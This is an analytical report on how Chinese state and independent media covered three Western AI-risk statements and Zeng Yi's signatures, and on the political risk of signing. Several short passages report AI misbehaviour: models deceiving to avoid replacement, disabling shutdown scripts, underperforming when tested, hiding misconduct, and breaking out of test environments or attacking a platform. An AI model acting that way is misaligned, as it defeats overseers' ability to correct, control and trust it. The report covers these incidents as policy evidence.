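Gong (2023), in *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*, quoted the letter's demand word for word. The article appeared on 13 April in the English pages of Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper. Gong reported the complaint that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks, then responded by citing harms that AI tools were already causing, such as biased answers and misinformation. OpenAI had said that "at some point" it might be important to have outside reviews before training new systems. Gong, like the letter, argued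 that this point had already arrived.

Gong named five signers, none of them Chinese, and judged that the letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit in which it is written is correct." The article ends with a call for more attention to AI laws and regulations, and contains no call for Chinese laboratories to pause.

Tsinghua University's CISS gave a more complete summary on 7 April, when it used the letter to teach English vocabulary. It set short extracts from the BBC, the Guardian, CNN and others beside Chinese translations, and included the letter's call for governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories did not act. It translated "pump the brakes", "moratorium" and "hiatus" all as *zanting*, the ordinary word for a pause, though it also gave other translations for two of them. The introduction predicted that the technology industry would be hard to persuade and that governments were unlikely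 to act quickly.

Censorship could explain the missing Chinese names, but so could reliance on Western news reports. CGTN drew on Reuters, Gong on Reuters, TIME and The Verge, and Tsinghua CISS on a dozen Western outlets. These outlets all concentrated on famous Western signers. A journalist in Beijing would have had to search the list of signatures to find Zeng, and that list had recently included a false entry for Xi Jinping.

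### Wenhui Daily's page of 12 May

Shen did find Zeng, and the headline of the interview in Wenhui Daily is a question about why he signed in support of a pause. The introduction refers to more than a thousand signatories, "including the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi". Shen described the demand as a pause of at least six months in "research and development" on systems more powerful than GPT-4. This is correct except that "research and development" is slightly too broad, because the letter was about training.

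Zeng defended the pause in the interview as a chance to prepare. Shen also wrote a longer, calmer feature, which the newspaper printed beside the interview. Its main expert was Liang Zheng, vice-dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

Liang described the "Collingridge dilemma": regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and by the time the effects are visible, it is often too late or too expensive to act. He thought people had repeatedly escaped this dilemma by adjusting as they went. Manufacturers fitted cars with brakes before selling them in large numbers, and engineers were still adding safety features such as airbags more than a century after the car's invention. He conceded that AI was developing "too fast", but saw no need for great alarm.

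His evidence was how quickly governments had reacted. In the about four months since ChatGPT's release, Britain had published a policy paper on AI, Italy had blocked the chatbot, and China's internet regulator had issued draft rules for generative AI on 11 April. Liang said the Chinese draft would require reliable training data and notices that content is AI-generated, and would impose liability for harm. He suggested strict control in high-risk fields and simple labelling for office work and entertainment.

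Shen's feature also gives a questionable reading of the letter. After listing its questions, including whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace people, Shen wrote that the signers feared AI would make human life meaningless and break down social relationships, not that it would soon surpass human intelligence. Some signers did worry mainly about society, as Zeng did in the interview, but the question about nonhuman minds is clearly about machines that outsmart people.

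Near its end, the feature cites Zhang Weiqiang of RealAI, a Tsinghua spin-off that detects AI-generated content and looks for security flaws in models. He said the technology was not so frightening as long as people could identify what it had produced and tell the public. He may be right about fake images, but his company sells detection tools, and detecting AI-generated content would do nothing about a system that escaped human control.

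Wenhui Daily presented a Chinese signer's views fairly and, on the same page, printed the more reassuring argument that existing regulators could cope. Newspapers often print two views of a controversy together, so the layout is not evidence that anyone ordered a rebuttal.

### Zeng's article in Global Times

Zeng responded to the extinction statement in an article he titled *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*. Global Times published it on 4 June 2023, five days after the statement's release, under the title *Global AI regulations needed urgently to ensure future human safety*. Both titles appear on the website of his ethics centre, where Zeng posted the full article.

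The new headline drops the mention of catastrophe and adds regulation, a word that does not appear in the body of his version. He proposed that developers release safety solutions, researchers put AI through extreme stress tests, and all countries join a "Global AI Safety Committee". Such a committee might lead to regulation, so the headline is a fair guess at what he wanted, but it is more specific than his text.

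The headline also places the danger in the future, although Zeng argued that the risks of today's AI were "much more pressing" than those of a superintelligence. The word "urgently" in the new headline keeps some of his point.

The note at the end of his version mentions the new title and no other change. Global Times may also have edited the body, but this is unconfirmed.

Zeng wrote that neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement was "aimed at impeding the development of AI". This is true of the extinction statement but generous to the pause letter, which called for a halt of at least six months to the most advanced training. Zeng described the purpose of both texts as "steady and healthy development", a phrase he used four times. Chinese officials often apply it to industries they want to grow.

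Even in this article he did not say that he had signed, so someone who read nothing else would take him for a sympathetic observer. He attributed the two texts to "international scholars and industry experts" and wrote that perhaps only a minority had signed so far, but the majority would eventually follow.

Later that month the official press moved further from the statements. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023) quotes Huang Tiejun of Peking University as saying that AI was a big challenge but people could manage it, much as ethics and laws manage human behaviour. The article presents the difficulty as one of international politics, quoting Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who accepted that regulation was urgent but then turned to the obstacles he saw in the United States.

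Global Times kept publishing Zeng. It printed his Security Council briefing on 19 July 2023, this time under his own title, according to a footnote in MIRI's memo. In November it also carried his views on misinformation, fairness and jobs. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2024) published similar remarks on its English website the following March, along with his warning that developers who train AI on human data without a safety framework cannot know what mistakes the AI is making.

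### The People's Daily interview of January 2026

The most prominent Chinese article on the superintelligence statement is *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why is the world paying attention to superintelligence?"), an interview with Zeng in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Peng Fei, a commentator for the paper, conducted the interview, which appeared on page 7 on 9 January 2026.

Peng began by saying that people talked about AGI with enthusiasm and about superintelligence with misgivings. He said that since October 2025 many scientists and well-known political and business figures had signed a statement calling on developers to put off work on superintelligence, and he asked why.

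Zeng answered that AGI is a tool with many uses, whereas many regard superintelligence as something close to a living being. He said a superintelligence would develop its own consciousness, and humans would struggle to understand its ideas and actions, let alone control them.

Zeng was explaining the signers' fear through his own theory of machine minds. His explanation goes beyond the statement, which defines superintelligence by what it can do. A system could outperform people at every cognitive task without being conscious, and the Future of Life Institute's case for a prohibition would still apply.

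Zeng also cited research on existing systems, though he did not name the studies. He said researchers had found that leading language models used deception to protect themselves when they faced replacement, and hid misconduct when they recognised that someone was testing them. If current models already behaved like this, he argued, people had more reason to worry about superintelligence.

Peng then raised Liang's argument from Wenhui Daily three years earlier, that every major technology had brought risks and people had eventually learned to keep the benefits and avoid the harm. Peng asked why superintelligence should be different. Zeng replied that no tool in history was comparable, because superintelligence might think for itself and do it better than people. Zeng added that the damage would not be limited to particular areas such as jobs, privacy or education.

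Zeng sees the central risks as loss of control and a failure of alignment, meaning that the system's goals do not match human values. Even a small mismatch could become catastrophic once a very capable system acted on it. A superintelligence would also inevitably learn bad human behaviour from the internet, which contains a great deal of it. Zeng wanted AI governance to act before accidents happen, whereas airbags came only after decades of them.

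Asked what to do, he said safety had to be the "first principle" of superintelligence. He said it should be like a gene that nobody can delete, and that developers should not lower safeguards even if the safeguards might make a model less capable. He thought repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation could deal with short-term problems such as privacy leaks and false information. For the long term, he again proposed machines that develop their own empathy and moral intuition.

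Peng's last question was about competition. He said some developed countries were pressing the accelerator "to the floor" on superintelligence. By 2026, China's leaders were already talking about being cautious about speed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that a year earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to driving on a highway, where nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control.

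Zeng warned that an arms race could do incalculable harm. He said that building the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for everyone would. He wanted an efficient international body with the power to act. He also wanted further work on the scientific panel and the dialogue on AI governance that the UN General Assembly had set up in August 2025.

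He then praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals for international rules that Beijing published in October 2023, as worth promoting worldwide. He ended by saying it was better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush for quick success and lead humanity into irreversible danger.

"Slow down slightly" is a much weaker request than a prohibition. Zeng explained sympathetically why others had signed, but he did not repeat their demand or say that he shared it. Peng did not introduce him as a signer and asked him why other people had signed, whereas Shen had asked him in 2023 why he himself signed. These details make it a little less likely that Zeng signed the superintelligence statement, though People's Daily may have preferred not to mention his signature.

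The reference to the Chinese initiative moves the interview away from what the statement's signers wanted, which was a prohibition until scientists and the public were satisfied. The practical proposals at the end of the interview are a UN process and a Chinese diplomatic programme. Zeng had proposed a global committee in the Global Times article without mentioning any Chinese plan, but the initiative did not exist until four months later. The published text doesn't show whether he brought up the initiative himself or an editor added the reference.

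### What China Daily changed

China Daily published excerpts from the interview in English on 12 February 2026, nearly five weeks later, under the headline *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry*. It removed Peng's questions, so the text reads like an essay, and added a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

The new English headline replaces the neutral question in the Chinese headline with advice to slow down, which makes Zeng's closing sentence the main message.

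People's Daily used the verb *zanhuan*, which means to put something off for the time being. China Daily wrote that an open letter had called for a temporary "prohibition". China Daily's wording is closer to the original statement because it keeps the word "prohibition", but "temporary" is misleading, since the prohibition has no end date and could last for decades or forever.

Both Chinese newspapers also left out the conditions for lifting the prohibition, which were scientific consensus and public support. CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* included both in its first sentence, so lack of space is a weak reason for omitting them. Readers of either Chinese report could not tell from it that the organisers wanted the public to have a say.

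China Daily also made the statement's support sound smaller, changing Peng's description of the supporters from a large number of scientists, politicians and business figures to "some scientists", including AI pioneers. The English version omits Zeng's remarks about models that deceive people and hide misconduct, which were the most concrete evidence in the interview, and his post as dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

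One cut makes China Daily's English text more even-handed. In People's Daily, Zeng said that "developed countries" with advanced technology had a particular duty to prevent reckless work on superintelligence. China officially describes itself as a developing country, so the sentence was about the United States and its allies. China Daily wrote of "countries with advanced AI technologies", which includes China. The English text also omits Peng's complaint about developed countries and the accelerator. The editors may have wanted to avoid offending foreign readers, or may only have been shortening the text.

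The passage about the Global AI Governance Initiative is in both versions, so China Daily did not add it for an audience abroad.

China Daily ran the excerpts again on 13 February with a few small wording changes. On 24 February the Macau Post Daily reprinted them as an "analysis by Jin Ding", apparently mistaking the credit on China Daily's illustration for the author's name.

The official press was less sympathetic when the call to slow down came from an American company. After Dario Amodei's appeal in September 2026, Global Times reported that Chinese experts saw both sides of the American debate as trying to contain China. Zeng's call was easier to publish because he also supported the UN and a Chinese proposal.

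### Hong Kong and independent outlets

The South China Morning Post interviewed Chinese signers, which the mainland's English-language newspapers had not done. Its report of early April 2023 presents the letter mainly through its supporters and gives one line to practitioners who accused it of spreading fear. The version that Communications Today reposted mentions the GPT-4 threshold but not the six-month length of the proposed pause.

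That version also gives fuller names than the text on the newspaper's site. It confirms that the signer surnamed Cai was Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University, and it identifies Zhang as Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Not counting Zeng, Zhang is the seventh mainland academic known to have signed at least one of the three statements. Zhao was Zhao Yaxiong, Tricorder's chief executive, who had previously worked at Amazon.

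The newspaper's report does not mention Zeng, although he was more prominent than anyone it quoted. He may not have signed yet, or the reporters may have overlooked him or failed to reach him.

TechNode, which covers Chinese technology in English, gave the Chinese signers of the extinction statement the most prominence. It named all three the day after the launch, and half of its four-sentence item is about them. It described the statement correctly but left out the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war, and it took no side.

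Foreign reporting also appeared in Chinese translation. On 3 June 2023, Fortune's Chinese edition published an article by Bove (2023) that singled out Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio from more than 300 signers. Bove included the objection that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already causing, and the suspicion that executives such as Altman want this distraction.

The full pause letter circulated on the Chinese social network WeChat. A copy on the aggregator Redian News has a complete translation, including the call for a government moratorium, and a partial list of signatories that includes Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong. Its headline begins "Danger!" and mentions Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The Future of Life Institute did not offer a Chinese translation of the letter.

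Asia Times, a Hong Kong-based website, described the superintelligence statement as the work of "mostly Western public intellectuals" and contrasted Western concern with Chinese discourse. The description is fair, but the contrast is too sharp, because Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had both signed, and People's Daily later explained the signers' fears to its readers with evident sympathy.

### What a small sample can show

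The table compares a convenience sample of ten pieces. Eight are wholly or partly in English, although most people in China read the news in Chinese.

| Date | Outlet | Language | Chinese signers named | Accuracy about the demand | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2023 | CGTN | English | None | Too broad at first, then correct | Relays Western critics, with replies |
| 3 April 2023 | China Daily | English | None | Mostly correct, without the moratorium | Endorses a pause |
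| Early April 2023 | South China Morning Post | English | Five, not including Zeng | Correct threshold, no duration | Mostly quotes supporters |
| 7 April 2023 | Tsinghua CISS | Chinese and English | None | Correct, with the moratorium | Doubts that it will happen |
| 13 April 2023 | Science and Technology Daily | English | None | Exact quotation | Endorses the spirit, then turns to regulation |
| 12 May 2023 | Wenhui Daily | Chinese | Zeng | Nearly correct | Supportive interview, calmer feature |
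| 31 May 2023 | TechNode | English | Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhan Xianyuan | Correct but partial | Neutral |
| 4 June 2023 | Global Times (Zeng's own text) | English | None | Softens the pause letter | Endorses both texts; headline turns to regulation |
| 9 January 2026 | People's Daily | Chinese | None | Softened, without the conditions | Sympathetic, then turns to the UN and China's initiative |
| 12 February 2026 | China Daily | English | None | "Temporary" prohibition, without the conditions | Same argument, stronger headline |

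Among the ten articles, one official outlet endorsed a pause and another interviewed a signer about his reasons. That is enough to show that official outlets neither ignored the statements nor uniformly attacked them. The articles also show that there was no absolute rule against naming Zeng as a signatory, at least in Shanghai in May 2023.

These articles are too few to show what coverage was typical or whether official policy changed between the endorsement of April 2023 and the calls for regulation that followed. China Daily's article and Gong's appeared only ten days apart in different newspapers, so the difference may simply be between two writers. English-language state media also write partly for foreigners and may give more room to a foreign petition than Chinese-language newspapers do.

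The sample includes nothing from Xinhua, the state news agency, or from Caixin and The Paper, two mainland outlets known for their reporting. Their absence from the table is a gap in the evidence, and any of them may have named Zeng, Yao or Zhang Ya-Qin.

There is no sign that anyone deleted coverage of the signatures. China Daily's call for a pause, Wenhui Daily's page and the headline about Zeng's signature are all on the newspapers' own sites. But deleted articles seldom leave a notice, and WeChat posts can disappear much more easily than a printed newspaper. To show deletion, one would need an archived copy of a page that has since vanished, ideally from the week of 22 October 2025, when two of China's best-known AI scientists had just signed a call for a prohibition.

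## What political risk did signing carry inside China?

Chinese authorities are not known to have punished or publicly criticised any scientist for signing any of the three statements. Zeng gained influence after he signed, and by 2026 China's leaders were warning about losing control of AI. But Zeng was already a government adviser in 2023, so his record is weak evidence of what a less established researcher risked. Calling for a halt to AI development has remained riskier than calling for rules.

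### Rules for staff of state institutes

Research institutes such as Zeng's count as "public institutions", a legal category that also includes state schools and hospitals. Their staff can lose rank or their jobs for breaches of discipline as well as crimes. The Communist Party's Organisation Department and the human resources ministry wrote the current disciplinary rules, which date from 6 November 2023. A staff newsletter from the Academy's Institute of Physics reprinted the rules in full, which shows that they apply to the Academy's scientists. The cases presented as warnings in the same issue involve embezzlement, misuse of research grants and research misconduct, not public statements.

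Article 2 places people in management posts under a separate law on sanctions for public officials, according to the copy that Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics circulated. It is unclear whether directing a laboratory and an ethics centre would put Zeng in that group. Article 3 requires punishment to fit the nature, circumstances and harm of the conduct. It also requires decisions to respect the principle that the Party manages officials and talent, so political judgement is part of the process.

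The law on public officials, which took effect in 2020, lists political offences, including spreading remarks that damage the authority of the constitution, the Party's leadership or the country's reputation, and harming national honour or interests in dealings with foreigners. A warning about AI does not obviously fit any of these, but the wording is broad. A scientist could not be sure in advance whether an official would treat the pause letter's call for a government moratorium as an ordinary policy proposal or, less plausibly, as an attack on national plans to develop AI.

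Party members have stricter obligations. The Party's disciplinary regulations, which Beijing Municipal Government posted as study material, require members to uphold the authority and unified leadership of the Central Committee. Zeng's Party membership is unconfirmed, so these regulations may not apply to him. Universities remind their staff of the regulations. In April 2024, Beijing Institute of Technology's study pack on Party discipline, *“党纪学习教育”学习专刊（第 1 期）* (2024), combined them with the law and the staff rules, partly for use in teachers' monthly half-day of political study.

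The staff rules and the current Party regulations both date from late 2023. Zeng signed the two earlier statements several months before that, when previous versions were in force. A scientist invited to sign the superintelligence statement in 2025 had to consider the newer texts.

It is unconfirmed whether a researcher at the Institute of Automation needs approval before signing a foreign organisation's statement. State institutes generally have to approve work trips abroad, so Zeng's employer probably knew about the Oxford dialogue in October 2023, but he could have signed a statement through a web form without telling anyone. China's law on foreign non-profits prohibits people in the country from accepting commissions or money from unregistered groups to carry out activities there, but signing an online statement involves neither.

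### Two earlier joint letters

Chinese authorities are wary of joint letters because they bring people together around a demand without the Party's involvement. The best-known example is Charter 08, a manifesto for multi-party democracy that about 300 intellectuals and activists published in December 2008. A year later a Beijing court sentenced Liu Xiaobo, one of the charter's main authors, to 11 years in prison.

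Ten years after Charter 08, by contrast, the government took the same position as a joint letter by scientists. In November 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment in a public letter and asked regulators to act. The government soon ordered He to stop his work, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

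Charter 08 challenged the Party's rule, whereas the 2018 letter criticised one scientist and defended the reputation of Chinese research. The letter's signers spoke before the government had announced a position, but they had good reason to expect its support because Chinese guidelines already prohibited what He Jiankui had done. In March 2023, by contrast, no Chinese rule prohibited training a model more powerful than GPT-4.

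The pause letter had more in common with the 2018 letter than with Charter 08. It called for regulation of a dangerous technology, and it listed heritable changes to human genes among the technologies that people have agreed to halt. But a foreign organisation wrote it, and it called for work to stop in an industry that the Chinese government wanted to expand. The extinction statement was safer because it criticised nobody and opposed no policy.

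These two letters are at opposite extremes, so they are a poor guide to how officials would treat a case between them. But they suggest that what a letter demands matters more to officials than the fact that people signed it jointly.

### Zeng's posts after he signed

In July 2023, less than four months after the pause letter came out, Zeng briefed the UN Security Council in a personal capacity. That October the UN Secretary-General appointed him to a new advisory body on AI. The Chinese government could not have given him either role, so neither proves official approval, but it could probably have made it hard for an employee of a state institute to accept them.

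His positions inside China are better evidence. Before he signed, he was on the National Governance Committee of New Generation AI, which Singer and colleagues describe as a high-level body that helps shape China's AI policies. A profile from April 2025 still lists him as a member, though officials who wanted to distance themselves from him could have removed him.

He also took on new posts in AI safety. In June 2024 he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", one of several efforts at the time to create a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. He went on to lead the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which has a similar role for the city of Beijing and appears to test Chinese models for safety. According to Responsible AI UK, he also directs the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment", the problem he raised at the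 Security Council, means keeping systems far more capable than people in line with human values.

The national counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Zeng helps to lead, launched in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including research groups under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues name Zeng as one of four notable figures who helped build it, but they place its centre at Tsinghua, where the other three work. They find its exact relationship with the government unclear, but consider its leaders' claim of official support credible.

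He has kept a high public profile since the superintelligence statement, with the Peking University lecture and the People's Daily interview. In April 2026 he appeared on Senator Bernie Sanders's panel in Washington alongside Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) publicised the event as a joint warning by American and Chinese scholars. By then, a leading state university evidently felt no need to hide an association with Tegmark.

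Zeng is not known to have been sanctioned or officially criticized for his signatures, though a private reprimand would leave no public trace. His record would look much the same if someone had told him in 2025 not to sign another foreign petition, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

Other prominent signers also did well. Andrew Yao signed the Oxford dialogue statement, and in 2024 Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. Yao then signed the superintelligence statement, and in May 2026 Tsinghua University was still advertising his and Zhang Ya-Qin's work on AI risk. Xi's letter shows that Yao's warnings had not made him unwelcome, though it was not about them.

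### Why his case may not generalise

Signing carried little risk for Zeng. Officials knew him as an adviser, he worked on AI ethics, and he had spoken about catastrophic risk for years. His Global Times article also presented the statements in a way that suited the government. A researcher without his connections would have had less protection if a superior had objected.

An objection would more likely have come from an employer than from the police. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Party officials, so research priorities follow national objectives. A head of department who disliked a signature could hold up a promotion or a trip abroad without starting a disciplinary case. People outside the department might never hear of it, and the researcher might not know the reason.

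A study of what happened to the signers would also miss any scientists who declined to sign because they expected trouble. If only people with good connections signed, their careers would look untroubled even if signing was dangerous for everyone else.

Less senior signers, such as the assistant professor Zhan Xianyuan and the associate professor Zhang Yizhe, would be a better test, but nobody has published an account of whether signing affected their careers. Zhang Jianyi's signature is also informative because his employer, the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, belongs to the Party's General Office and trains people for sensitive government work. His name was still on the Center for AI Safety's list in October 2024, so if his employer knew he had signed, it had not made him withdraw by then.

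### How the official language changed

Chinese officials were concerned about losing control of AI before the Western statements appeared. In a 2021 document on AI ethics, the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control at all times. China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council meeting at which Zeng spoke that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people should be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That would mean shutting down a dangerous system, whereas the pause letter's signatories asked developers not to train one.

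The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing published in October 2023, used less vivid language. In the passages MIRI quotes, the government called for technology to prevent AI risks and supported UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. A few weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at a British summit acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

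In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. It did not specify which risks it meant, but listed the goal alongside other public safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer found growing concern about loss of control in a Chinese standards roadmap published that year.

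Xi himself addressed the subject in July 2026, in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the English version, *Full text*, Xi (2026) called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also compared AI to a horse, but to a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

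It was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*. She doubted that he meant the same thing as Western safety researchers. "Control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. His distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" could mean he was worried about flaws in the models themselves, but she was not certain.

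Two months later, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, was much more specific. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that refused to stop when users told them to, and disabled the shutdown script so they could finish their task. In other reports, models deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The committee also warned that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that people might not be able to predict or control how fast or in what direction it developed.

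These are problems with a system's own behaviour, which is what Western researchers usually mean by loss of control. Zeng had described two of them, deception and hidden misconduct, in People's Daily that January. The framework makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials mean only political control, although a technical committee's text does not prove what Xi had in mind. Xinhua's announcement of the framework, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says the committee prepared it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator.

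Zeng and his fellow signers may have contributed to the change. Singer and colleagues give the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit some credit for it, though they think safety still came second to economic growth. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, explains the change differently. She argues that Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of large models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and took it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. Both accounts could be true, but Lu's better explains why Xi spoke about safety in 2026, three years after Zeng signed.

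Not every part of the government has adopted this language. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six dangers of AI, summarised in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The first is that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and threaten the Party's system. The others are cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopolies, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. The list doesn't include loss of control, and Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay doesn't mention human extinction.

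Chen's essay is relevant because his ministry handles foreign infiltration. A security official who sees AI mainly as a weapon for hostile foreigners may be less sympathetic to a foreign petition than a standards engineer who worries about models resisting shutdown. But the essay is not about petitions, and there is no evidence that the ministry took an interest in any of the three statements.

### Warnings became safer than calls to stop

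Official support for AI development grew alongside official concern about its dangers. Zeng signed the pause letter shortly before China's internet regulator published strict draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. The final version that July gave equal weight to development and safety, a change Singer and colleagues describe as part of an effort to revive the economy after the pandemic. A call to pause therefore fitted government policy less well by summer than it had in spring.

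In September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry acknowledged the dangers of AI but rejected American appeals to slow its development. On 15 September the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, relaying Bloomberg, reported that Beijing saw AI as an important source of growth and showed no willingness to slow down voluntarily.

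The new framework takes the same approach. It calls for work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks, but makes promoting innovation the "first priority". According to Vedomosti, Dario Amodei made his appeal partly because OpenAI's test agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. That attack closely resembles the framework's example of models breaking into real systems, so the committee may have had the same event in mind. Amodei concluded that developers should slow down, while the committee concluded that they needed better safeguards.

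| Demand | Statement | Official Chinese position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Extinction statement | Broadly compatible; the Party's theoretical journal has warned of threats to human survival |
| Regulate and monitor powerful AI | Pause letter | Supported by Xi |
| Stop training the most powerful models for at least six months | Pause letter | No voluntary slowdown; Foreign Ministry rejects American appeals |
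| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Superintelligence statement | No known position |

The change in official language has therefore probably made signing a general warning less risky. Discussing the Western texts is also acceptable in official settings. For example, Yang and colleagues at Fudan University cited both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement in a report for the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke.

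In 2023, Zeng could not have known that the leadership would later speak this way. He could rely only on the older principle of human control, his standing as an adviser and a policy debate that was still fairly open.

Signing a new pause letter may be riskier than before, because a pause could now hold back Chinese companies as well. The Foreign Ministry has also publicly opposed slowing down, so a signer at a state institute would be openly disagreeing with the government.

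The political risk of signing the superintelligence statement is harder to judge. Gao Wen opposes a general slowdown but, Free Press Journal reported, makes an exception for systems that rewrite their own goals. This suggests that even an opponent of a general slowdown might accept some limits on superintelligence. But the statement would also give the public a say in when the prohibition ends. China's leaders have not offered the public a vote on whether to build AI, although they say they want it to serve the people.

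## How were the Chinese signatures read abroad?

Some foreign commentators suspected that the Chinese signers wanted to hold back American laboratories. Others saw their signatures as a possible basis for an agreement between China and the United States. The signatures alone are weak evidence for either view, because signing required little of the signers and committed no government. Zeng's statements to Chinese readers, and to an American audience in April 2026, are more informative.

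### The suspicion of a rival's motive

Das (2023) accused the Chinese signers of the pause letter of sharing an "ulterior motive" with Elon Musk. The article, *Halting AI*, appeared on the Indian news site Firstpost on 5 April, within a week of the letter's publication. Musk was hiring a team to compete with OpenAI, so he stood to gain if OpenAI stopped. Das thought China was in a similar position, because it could not get the latest processors and Baidu had backed out of a public showing of its chatbot, Ernie Bot.

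The best argument for this reading is that Chinese companies were still well below the GPT-4 threshold, so a Chinese signer was asking Americans to bear the burden of a pause.

But Das gives no evidence of what the signers wanted. Das quotes Cai Hengjin on AI outgrowing human imagination and Alfonso Ngan on university assessment, then discusses the troubles of China's AI industry without linking either man to that industry. Ngan's university would have needed time to rethink its assessments no matter which country had built the chatbot. Das does not mention Zeng, whose laboratory was not building a competitor to GPT-4. The Chinese executives who stood to gain most from an American pause had publicly rejected the idea.

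The Center for Data Innovation, an industry group whose backers included Google, warned against the United States "hitting pause on the technology, and allowing China to gain an advantage," as quoted in ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’*. The group's director, Daniel Castro, added that the signers had no evidence of an unprecedented existential risk.

This warning is about the effects of a pause, so it could be right even if every Chinese signer was sincere. The group assumed that the United States would stop alone, but the letter called for a verifiable pause by all key developers. The letter did not explain how anyone would check that a laboratory in Beijing had stopped, and without such checks the group's concern was reasonable.

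Other sceptics doubted that the Chinese were worried at all. Thomas Mahnken, of the defence think tank CSBA, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about the risks in China. Logogram quotes him and calls that assumption "quite silly".

### The hope of an agreement

In its 2026 memo, MIRI lists Zeng's two signatures among statements that it believes show a Chinese desire to coordinate on AI. The list also includes Xi Jinping's public agreement with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

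MIRI does not explain how a professor's signature would help two governments reach an agreement. A plausible answer is that negotiators need people on both sides who already accept that the danger is shared. Zeng, who advises the Chinese government, signed the same one-sentence statement as the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His signature on the pause letter is more relevant, because a pause by all key developers would have required Chinese participation.

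But the memo combines evidence of very different weight. Xi's agreement with Biden was a head of state's public position, while Zeng's signatures express one scientist's opinion. MIRI also leaves out contrary evidence. Its update of 13 October 2026 includes a Chinese safety framework from September but not the Foreign Ministry's rejection that month of American appeals to slow down. The memo is good evidence that influential people in China worry about losing control of AI, but much weaker evidence that China would accept a pause.

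### The Sanders panel

The two readings came into conflict on 29 April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a public discussion of existential risk at the Capitol in Washington. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), the discussion lasted about 75 minutes, and Zeng and Xue Lan joined by video from China, where it was 7 a.m. on 30 April. The other speakers were Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Sanders introduced Tegmark as the organiser of the pause letter and Krueger as the initiator of the extinction statement. He read from both texts but did not mention that Zeng had signed them.

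Sanders asked whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Tegmark thought the risk was probably much higher than 20%, and Krueger put it above 50% if nobody acted. Zeng also thought the warnings were justified, but gave no number.

His answer is the best evidence so far on whether he signed the superintelligence statement. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he mentions the "superintelligence statement raised by the colleagues here" and continues, "When we say that we should stop superintelligence". He then repeats a point he had made "on the web", that there is no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough, and no practical way to do it. An anonymous blog had attributed almost the same words to him two days after the statement's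 launch.

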